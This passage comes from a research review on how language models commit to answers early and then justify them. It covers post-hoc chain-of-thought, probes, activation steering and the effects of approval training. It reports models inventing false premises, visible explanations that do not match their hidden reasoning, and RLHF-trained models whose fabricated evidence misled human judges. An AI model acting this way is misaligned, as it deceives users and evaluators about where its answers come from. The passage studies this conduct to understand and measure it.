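GPT-4's error rate for a single prime was 7.4%, so this formula predicts an error rate of 20.6% for three primes. The actual rate was 70.4%. For senators, *e* was zero, yet GPT-4 got 60.2% of the combined questions wrong. The number of its replies containing a snowballed claim rose from 55 to 656.

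After reading the replies, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models were again committing to answers early. The models were instructed to work in steps, but a list of three states or three numbers can lead a model to begin with a verdict on each. If they are right, these results show how unreliable the instruction is at getting a model to reason first, and provide little evidence about how well reasoning first works when a model does it.

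The new wording may also have contributed. Asking *which* of three states had such a senator suggests that at least one did, but the right answer was always none. The prime set also has a flaw, though it may affect only the published example. In that example, the question is whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime. Zhang and colleagues meant to use only primes, but 2171 is 13 × 167, so a model that answered "yes" would be right.

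### Answering and then justifying

The main result in *Post-Reasoning* is easy to misread as evidence against the findings above. With hidden thinking switched off, Sin and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the model to state its final answer immediately, but one also told it to justify that answer. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, the prompt that asked for a justification scored higher in 99 of 117 comparisons (84.62%).

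The experiment compares two prompts, one asking for an answer alone and the other for an answer followed by a justification. Neither lets the model reason before it commits to an answer. Adding a justification after the answer raised GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy on AMC 12 by about one percentage point, from 15.5% to 16.6%, while hidden thinking before the answer raised it by about 64 points, to 79.3%.

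The average gain of 15.57% is relative, and it looks larger than it is because many of the starting scores were very low. Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.4% to 10.7% on AMC 12, a relative gain of 142%, but it still answered about nine in ten questions wrong.

Asking a model to justify its answer afterward can improve the answer. The instruction is part of the prompt, so the model has already processed it when it computes the answer. Sin and colleagues note that a user can stop the model right after the answer and keep the benefit. They suggest that a model prompted to justify its answer does some of the computation for the justification before it answers.

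To test whether the instruction's content matters, they asked three open models to follow the answer with a summary or a statement of confidence instead of a justification. On GPQA, the average score was 32.6% with a summary, 34.5% with a confidence statement and 35.9% with a justification. The summary score was slightly below the 33.7% the same models averaged when they gave only the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the three requests ranked in the same order, but even the summary scored about two points higher than the answer alone, so part of the benefit there evidently doesn't come from justification.

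Sin and colleagues scored only the answers and didn't check whether the justifications were true, which is what matters for snowballing. A model that gives only an answer makes no supporting claims that could be false. With the second prompt, which instructed the model to defend its answer, GPT-5.4 Mini was still wrong 83.4% of the time on AMC 12. The prompt could therefore reduce errors slightly while greatly increasing the number of false claims a user reads.

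The same doubt applies to their fine-tuned models. Sin and colleagues had ten open models write explanations for the known answers to about 3,500 maths problems, then trained the models on those explanations but not on the answers themselves. Scores improved in 82 of 90 settings. The training also gave the models practice in justifying an answer they had already been given. All the answers in the training data were correct, and the researchers did not examine what the trained models wrote in support of wrong answers.

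### Walk or drive

Two studies from 2026 use a single question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Many models recommend walking, usually with sensible remarks about short distances.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a system prompt of about ten lines, with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result (STAR). Claude correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo next added the same STAR instructions to the prompt for InterviewMate, a job interview coaching program. That prompt was more than 60 lines long, and Claude's accuracy fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Hidden thinking was off throughout, so any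 reasoning had to happen in the visible reply.

Jo attributes the drop to instructions in the longer prompt that push the model to state its conclusion first, naming "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". This is plausible but not established. The full prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't contain the second phrase, and the first continues with "not generalities", so it could just as well be a request for concrete detail. The long prompt also includes instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning, and to speak as a job candidate. Any of these could have caused the drop. To isolate the effect of order, Jo would have had to add a conclusion-first instruction to the short prompt and change nothing else.

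In a separate manual trial in the study, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car has to get to the wash, and ended by telling the user to drive. The steps contradict the opening answer, although Jo calls them a rationalization of it. This makes the reply a poor example of snowballing, though a good one of early commitment. GPT-3.5's answer about 17077 similarly opened with "No" and then correctly showed that the number was prime.

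A correct answer didn't always reflect correct reasoning. Under the long prompt, six replies recommended driving, but only two of them mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

### A model that thinks and still walks

The second study, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same question to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under five system prompts. The model answered 21 times per prompt with thinking on and 21 times with thinking off, for 210 replies in all. Each set of 21 had 20 replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and one produced with greedy decoding. The model recommended walking in 194 replies, driving in 10, and neither in 6. Among the sampled replies, the share of wrong answers ranged from 85% to 100% across prompts in both modes.

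Thinking helped a little. Averaged over the five prompts, 95% of sampled replies were wrong with thinking off and 89% with it on, and nine of the ten correct replies had thinking on. But the model was still usually wrong when it reasoned first, which is an obvious exception to the pattern in the maths results.

Jo nearly reported that thinking clearly reduced wrong answers. In the first run, which limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the error rate with thinking on was 45% to 95%, which looked like a clear improvement. Jo then read the 35 thinking replies that had been scored as giving no recommendation. In 31 of them, the model had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Because these replies didn't recommend walking, the wrong answer, they had lowered the error rate. Jo reran all the thinking replies with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None of them was cut off, and most of the improvement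 disappeared.

Length limits can distort any comparison of answering first with reasoning first. Long reasoning reaches the limit much more often than a quick answer does, so the results depend on whether unfinished replies are scored as wrong, scored as right or left out.

With the STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score, but Qwen3-8B was wrong every time, with and without thinking. Jo suggests that the "Action" step forces an early commitment. In STAR, though, the action comes third, after the situation and the task, so the format nominally puts reasoning first. That order doesn't help if none of the steps contains the fact that decides the question. In one reply that Jo examines, the model's hidden reasoning covered walking speed, weather and effort, as if the question were a matter of preference, and only briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash.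 The visible reply then gave "Action: Walk to the car wash."

The replies alone can't show whether the model had settled on walking before it began to think or simply reasoned badly. Jo looked for evidence in the model's activations, and that work belongs with the other research on answers that precede the written reasoning. The replies also don't show snowballing in the strict sense, because the model supports its wrong answer with true but irrelevant statements, such as that 100 metres is a short walk.

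Both studies use the same single question, and the second tests only one model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The question's wording makes walking look attractive, much like a trick question. The error rate of 85% to 100% comes from Qwen3-8B on this question and shouldn't be generalized to larger models or other questions.

### When a program sets the order

Developers often require a model to reply in a fixed format that other software can read, such as JSON, which consists of named fields. The model fills in the fields in order, so if the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model answers first. A developer who included a reasoning field may still believe that the model is reasoning its way to the answer. Swapping the two fields makes the model reason first and takes no extra effort.

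In the March 2026 study, Jo cites a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%. One cause was that the format could make a model fill in the answer before it had finished reasoning. Jo also cites a 2025 proposal by Banerjee and colleagues to let the model reason freely and apply the format only afterwards. Strict formats can also reduce performance in other ways, such as by restricting the words a model may use, so the whole drop can't be attributed to answering too early.

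The same logic applies to models that grade other models' work. A model that writes a score before its explanation can't use the explanation to choose the score, and may then find fault with a good answer to justify a low score. Writing the comments first lets it base the score on them. This follows from how models produce text, but the size of the effect on scores has to be measured.

### An answer first, after hidden reasoning

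A reasoning model often starts its visible reply with the answer and then explains it, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but it doesn't have to guess because it has already worked through the problem in its hidden reasoning.

An instruction about the visible reply can still interfere with a model's hidden reasoning. When Sin and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to state its answer immediately, with thinking switched on, the model left its thinking empty for 78% of the problems from AMC 8, a competition for younger students. It got 23.5% of the problems right, compared with 91.8% when the prompt also asked for a justification. The larger Qwen3-14B scored above 92% either way. The three commercial models, with thinking set to low, also did better on every benchmark when the prompt asked for a justification, by 4.3 percentage points on average. A reasoning model asked for a quick answer may sometimes give one without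 reasoning first.

Once the hidden working has produced an answer, the model writes its visible explanation separately, and the two don't have to agree. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch*, built a benchmark called ICBench that includes a check for this kind of mismatch. They divide a reply into hidden reasoning steps *t*ʳ, the conclusion *t*ᵃ that the model reaches in its hidden working, the visible explanation *c* and the final answer *a*:

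reply = (*t*ʳ, *t*ᵃ, *c*, *a*).

In a consistent reply, the final answer *a* matches *t*ᵃ, the answer reached in the hidden working, and the explanation *c* gives the reasons that led to it. Yang and colleagues describe replies that fail in different ways. In one, the model concludes in its hidden working that a sum is 70 and then gives 777 as the final answer. In another, the model's result isn't among the options of a multiple-choice question. In its hidden working, the model attributes this to a typo or a miscalculation, but its visible reply presents option A as correct based on the information provided. In a third, the user says that everyone else chose A, and the model chooses A with a page of calculation that doesn't mention the remark.

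The second case is the closest to snowballing. The model has in effect guessed, and the visible explanation justifies that guess after the fact, although thousands of tokens of reasoning may have come before it. A reader who sees only the visible reply can't tell this explanation from one that reports how the model found its answer.

Yang and colleagues tested open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families and found that all of them sometimes explained an answer with reasons that differed from their hidden reasoning. This included the larger models, which were generally steadier in other respects, such as giving the same answer to a question in two different settings. The researchers call this mismatch "scheming", which is too strong for most of the examples, because a model that writes a tidy solution after a messy guess may only be imitating the tidy solutions it learned from.

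All the inconsistencies became more common when the model skipped its thinking or was told to keep its reply within a token limit. The result for shorter replies is more informative, because when a model skips its thinking, there is little for its explanation to contradict. Developers have good reasons to shorten hidden reasoning, since it costs money and makes users wait, but if they measure only accuracy, they won't know whether the explanations have become less truthful about where the answers came from.

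A visible explanation can be correct even when it doesn't match the model's hidden reasoning. A model can guess the right answer and then write a valid proof of it, or reason badly before answering and still give a sound explanation. To find out whether reasoning models still produce snowballed claims, researchers would need to apply the separate-question test to the visible explanations these models give for wrong answers. ICBench instead compares two parts of the same reply.

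## Answers settled before the written reasoning begins

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can still be a justification of an answer that was already fixed. That may be why the small reasoning model in Jo's car-wash study usually recommended walking even after hidden thinking. The text alone can't confirm this, because a justification of a fixed answer can match a genuine derivation word for word.

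Researchers first looked for post-hoc reasoning by altering the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts that favoured one answer, and models often chose it and justified it plausibly without mentioning the prompt's influence. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it, replaced it with filler or inserted mistakes. The answer sometimes changed, but on many tasks it stayed the same. According to *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, Gao (2023) changed a number in the working of arithmetic problems by up to 3, and some GPT models still reached the right answer. The written steps therefore don't always determine the answer, but these experiments can't show when a model settles on it.

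Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this kind of test into a score. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. Their score compares the probability of the answer with the reasoning, *p*₁, and without it, *p*₀:

necessity = (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀) / −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₀).

A score near 0 means the model gives the same answer about as readily without reasoning, and a score near 1 means the answer depends on the reasoning. The score can mislead when a model is almost certain. A drop from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, while a drop from 50% to 10% scores only 0.54, although the reasoning made a much bigger difference in the second case. A low score also doesn't prove that the model had settled on its answer beforehand, because it may be able to work out the answer in one step when told to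 skip the reasoning.

### Reading the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the activations of five small non-reasoning models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. The four tasks, each with two possible answers, were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from statements about the order of three things.

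Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activations *x* at that final colon, before the model had written anything. They then averaged the activations over 500 training questions per task, separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

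This is a *difference-of-means probe*. For each of 500 new questions, its score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*, which is higher when the activations point towards "yes". The researchers evaluated the probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

They also tested how much the models needed their reasoning. They took 50 correct replies per model and task and replaced the reasoning either with three dots or with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range of AUCs and averages the other figures over the five models:

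| | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 | 7% | 68% |
| Social judgements | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 | 6% | 32% |

Gemma 2 2B got only 77.2% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the model's mistakes too, rather than merely detecting the correct answer.

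Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are easier to predict on tasks where reasoning helps less. The results on the four tasks fit this only roughly. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logic, yet the probes predicted answers far better on sports. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning of the five models (24.2 points), yet its answers were the easiest to predict.

The probe and the removal test can also give conflicting results. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers when the three dots replaced its reasoning, although the probe had predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.956. The dots themselves may have disrupted its answers, since it got 77.8% of the sports questions right when prompted to give only an answer.

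The anachronism results show that a model can abandon an answer it settled on early. The probes predicted those answers almost perfectly and the models hardly needed their reasoning, but misleading reasoning still overturned 68% of the answers.

### Steering a model into false premises

To find out whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the other answer at every token of the reply:

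*x* ← *x* + α*w*.

The researchers varied α between −20 and 20. Any large push can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing between two options will change its answer about half the time. As a control, they pushed the activations equally far in a random direction perpendicular to *w*. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random one for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

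GPT-5-mini then checked the replies in which steering had produced a wrong answer, judging whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Cox and colleagues had predicted two kinds of failure. In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the wrong answer. In *non-entailment*, the premises are all true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

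In a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model without steering gave a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and called the sentence plausible. In a logic question, another steered model was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. It wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and so concluded that Ada had won. In a case of non-entailment, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

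The Messi reply closely resembles a snowballed claim. The model made a false claim in support of a wrong answer, and its unsteered reply to the same question did not contain that claim. But the researchers caused the wrong answer by altering the activations, and they didn't ask the model about the false claim in a new conversation.

Such justifications were a minority. In a random sample of 200 classified replies, 47 were confabulations, 40 were cases of non-entailment, and 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. GPT-5-mini judged the remaining five sound. Replies with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that some of them occurred because steering had damaged the model. The classification is somewhat noisy, since GPT-5-mini gave the same label to only 81.5% of the replies when it judged them again.

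Cox and colleagues argue that the direction represents something like the answer the model has settled on. They consider two other explanations, each of which fits some of the results. Because they steered every token, including the final answer, steering may have changed the answer directly, which would explain the reply about limes. In the Messi case, steering may have changed the premise, and the model may then have reasoned correctly from the new one. Steering only the reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers leave that to future work.

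Cox and colleagues found much weaker results for GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed barely more answers than random pushes. The researchers suggest that training makes reasoning models depend more on what they write. Their steering method may also work poorly on such models.

### Asking for the answer after every sentence

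Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested reasoning models without using activations. They stopped the hidden reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, which gave a series of answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer before any reasoning. Models often switched answers for a sentence or two and then switched back, so the researchers also made a smoothed series that ignores these brief changes.

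For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures apparently come from the smoothed series, and they combine very different tasks:

| | Answer changed, before smoothing | Answer changed, after smoothing | Tokens after the last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 856 |
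| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 107 |
| Maths with numeric answers | 80.6% | 76.5% | 1,193 |

The model almost always chose the same tool with or without reasoning, but its reasoning usually changed its answers to maths problems. The overall 32% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and would be about 43% without the tool questions.

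Datta and colleagues also used harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of the GPQA science questions), recent competition maths, and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions). On these, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the answer had stopped changing.

### Why a stable answer can still be a reasoned one

Some of the reasoning after a model's last change of answer may be checking, although the title of the paper by Datta and colleagues implies that it is all explanation. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. If a model's first answer is right for 80 of 100 questions and its reasoning corrects 10 of the other 20, the reasoning halves the number of errors while changing only 10% of the answers.

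We also can't tell which change of answer was the last until the model has finished, because the next sentence might still have changed it again. An answer that stops changing halfway through may be the result of the first half of the reasoning.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* offers a more precise measure for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes/no question, it uses the same kind of log-odds as Armstrong, written δ, where each answer's probability includes all its specified wordings. The researchers calculated δ at every token before the model's verdict. They count the model as committed from the first token where δ is at least 2 in favour of the eventual answer (a probability of about 88%), provided that δ doesn't then change sign before the verdict.

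In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was asked whether the sum of four numbers was even and told to write five lines with the verdict at the end. The verdict came at token 43 on average, and the model had committed to an answer about 17 tokens earlier. By then it had written more than half its reply, so it had probably worked out the answer by reasoning. When asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model committed after only about 5 tokens, 31 tokens before its verdict. It was right every time on the first task but only 84.4% of the time on the second.

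In eight of the wrong replies to the second question, the model committed later than usual, an average of 18.63 tokens before the verdict compared with 31.10 for that task overall. These replies don't fit the idea that committing early leads to errors, which the difference in accuracy might suggest. The measure tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not that answer is true.

Commitment in this sense also doesn't prove that δ controls the answer. The researchers could shift δ slightly by steering, but this did not reliably change what the model wrote. In a stricter rerun that detected the verdict more reliably, the model still committed before giving the verdict, but fewer tokens ahead of it.

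### Recall questions and questions that need steps

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer at different points in its reasoning. They read the model's activations with a probe, interrupted the reasoning to force an answer, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. They call the reasoning *performative* if the probe can predict the answer long before the text indicates one.

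On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe was accurate almost from the start and Gemini caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the tests was weaker and even the hard GPQA-Diamond questions showed some of the effect.

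The probe could predict answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier for the full DeepSeek-R1 than for smaller models trained to imitate it. This is probably because the large model already knows more of the facts, so it may only need to recall an answer that a smaller model has to reason out.

"Performative" is a loaded word for some of this behaviour. Asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. A careful person who was fairly sure of the answer might do the same. In another case, the probe first predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and its reasoning corrected the early lean towards a wrong answer. The probe's prediction changed too.

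Boppana and colleagues also looked at steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. They describe these as occurring almost exclusively in replies with large shifts in confidence, but their figures show a weaker pattern. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 replies by DeepSeek-R1. Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those replies and 4.5% in the others. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it also appears in replies where the probe's confidence stays high.

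Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that settles the answer. They too forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ in it. Their *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

*i*\* = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

In gpt-oss-20b, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test, while in Gemma 4 26B it often came after 13% to 23%. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b sometimes became fairly confident in another answer and then rejected it, so its early reasoning did affect the result.

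To test the text on each side of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths problems by between 1 and 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer:

| | Numbers changed before the boundary | Numbers changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of numbers | 61% | 95% |
| 50% of numbers | 27% | 72% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the undamaged first part when the changes came after the boundary. When the changes came before it, the researchers had removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no undamaged text to use. Later text can still matter, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating this text as useless.

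Scalena and colleagues also report that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena's team kept only cases in which reasoning clearly helped and dropped those the model could answer correctly without it. This removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues had found the strongest effect, so it isn't surprising that difficulty mattered less among the rest.

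The results suggest that models often settle on an answer before reasoning when they can recall it or judge it immediately. When a question needs several steps, they more often reach the answer during the reasoning, although they may continue writing long afterwards. Reasoning before answering should therefore protect best against wrong answers to problems that need calculation, and least against confident mistakes about facts.

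### When the first impression is strong

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined those confident mistakes more directly. In people, confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. To estimate a model's initial belief *B* about a question *Q*, the researchers measured the probability it gave each option without reasoning. They then split the process into writing the reasoning *R* and choosing the answer *A*:

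*P*(*A*, *R* | *Q*, *B*) = *P*(*R* | *Q*, *B*) × *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*, *B*).

The initial belief can influence which reasons the model writes and how it uses them.

The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model strongly favoured one option, it wrote shorter reasoning, focused on that option, and did less to rule out the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original answer. When the model was confident in a wrong answer, reasoning rarely corrected it.

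These are correlations, and in many cases they have an innocent cause, since an easy question produces high confidence and needs only a short explanation. The researchers also averaged over groups of questions before computing the correlations, which removes noise and can make a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions.

Their comparison across subjects is still informative. Reasoning raised accuracy on algebra problems by 12.6 to 28.4 percentage points in the three models they tested. On common-sense questions, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised OLMo2-7B's from 62.3% to 76.6%, so the effect of reasoning doesn't depend only on the type of question.

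Wan and colleagues also expected reasoning to help more if the prompt supplied the relevant facts, because the model would rely less on its prior beliefs. They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The gain from reasoning grew from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but shrank from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B.

### Reasoning towards an answer someone else supplied

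When a prompt hints at an answer, researchers know which answer the model might be trying to justify. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside a model and found a case in which it worked backward from a hinted answer. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, the model took its answer directly from the prompt, not from its written steps. This is unusually direct evidence of post-hoc reasoning, but a single case can't show how common it is.

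Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested many more cases in three small models. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once per option with a hint towards that option. If a model switched to the hinted option, they called its reasoning *motivated*. Models switched least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, which matches the pattern in the studies without hints.

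The researchers then trained probes on the activations just before the reasoning began. Among replies that didn't mention the hint, the probes predicted which would be motivated with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, well above chance but far below the near-perfect scores that Cox and colleagues reported for their easiest tasks. These scores don't prove that the model had already adopted the hinted answer, because a model may follow hints more often when it is unsure, and the probes could be detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on.

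The researchers also tracked information about the hint through the reasoning. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the beginning and 95% at the end, but in the middle its accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also identify the hinted option at the end of replies that hadn't followed it, so a model can represent a hint without following it.

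*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful to how a model reached its answer even if it leaves out a hint, an omission researchers often treat as unfaithful. One of its tests takes replies that the usual method labels unfaithful, replaces their reasoning with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

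Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. A helpful hint may match the answer the model would have reached anyway, which leaves less to explain. Failure to mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that the model was concealing the source of its answer.

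In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the hint that changed the most answers was an earlier turn saying "The answer is (A)", which the researchers wrote but attributed to the model. The user then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This setup is close to early commitment, and the result fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier answer. But asking for an explanation implies that the answer is worth defending, so some of the effect may come from the user's wording. Because Mirtaheri and Belkin compared only the chosen options, their results can't show how often the models supported the planted answer with claims they would have rejected on their own.

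## What training does to the effect

How readily a model defends a wrong answer depends partly on its training, and the usual explanation is training on human approval. The argument is that raters prefer direct, confident replies and find it harder to fault a coherent defence of a wrong answer than a reply that visibly takes the answer back. A reward model trained on their ratings would pick up both preferences, and the language model would then learn to answer at once and defend what it has written.

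*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a version of this argument, in which raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and the model learns to produce text that looks like knowledge. That paper is conceptual, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Some steps have much more of it than others:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer direct, confident replies | Partly supported: they dislike hedging but don't favour emphatic certainty |
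| Raters fault a retraction more than a coherent defence | Mostly inferred |
| Reward models pick up both preferences | Good for confidence, indirect for coherence |
| The model learns to defend its first answer | One disputed experiment, and mostly from reading examples |

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with words that stress certainty and −1.86 for hedged statements. The researchers had expected human raters to favour stressed certainty, but the raters' choices showed only a dislike of hedging. These results still favour early commitment, because a bare "No" is a plain statement.

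In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a test for reward models. When two copies of a reply differed only in that score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the reply was the worse of its original pair.

The researchers then changed the reward. They computed the ordinary reward *r̂* with the confidence score removed, kept a running average *r̄* of such rewards, and rescaled the stated confidence *s* to lie between 0 and 1. The new reward was

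*r* = *r̂* + 2(*r̂* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

A reply that states full confidence gains a point of reward if it scores one point above average and loses a point if it scores one point below. Models trained this way stated confidence that matched their accuracy better than models trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward, so the ordinary reward caused at least some of the overconfidence. But the models stated their confidence at the end of a reply, while snowballing starts with an answer at the beginning, and a model can state high confidence in an answer it has just corrected.

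The evidence on coherence comes from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they showed the reward model the solutions without the problem, the average was still 66.1%.

This is weaker evidence against the reward models than the title suggests. A written solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem, and all 16 solutions were attempts at the same problem. Changing the numbers in the problem so that it no longer matched the solution moved the scores more than deleting the problem did. The reward models were also trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not on human approval. Still, the results suggest that a solution can score well on its internal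 coherence alone.

None of these studies measured how raters or reward models score a retraction. A direct test would have them choose between two versions of a reply that opens with a wrong answer, one that goes on to defend the answer and one that corrects it. Raters might well prefer the correction if they notice that the answer is wrong. The argument holds only if they miss the error often enough for the tidier defense to win.

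### More convincing, no more correct

The best-known evidence for the last step comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages by stating which of two options it chose and then arguing for it. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In a separate experiment, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests.

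People then judged the output from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program:

| | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
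| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward mattered.

Before approval training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which made the error easy to spot. After training, it argued more consistently, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. One reply supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research.

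This is the closest published evidence that approval training makes a model stick to its first answer. But Wen and colleagues based it on reading examples and did not count how often the model changed sides. Drifting from A to B is also different from openly admitting a mistake. They also did not ask the model about its invented evidence in a new conversation, so the model may not have known that some of it was false.

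### What the training left out

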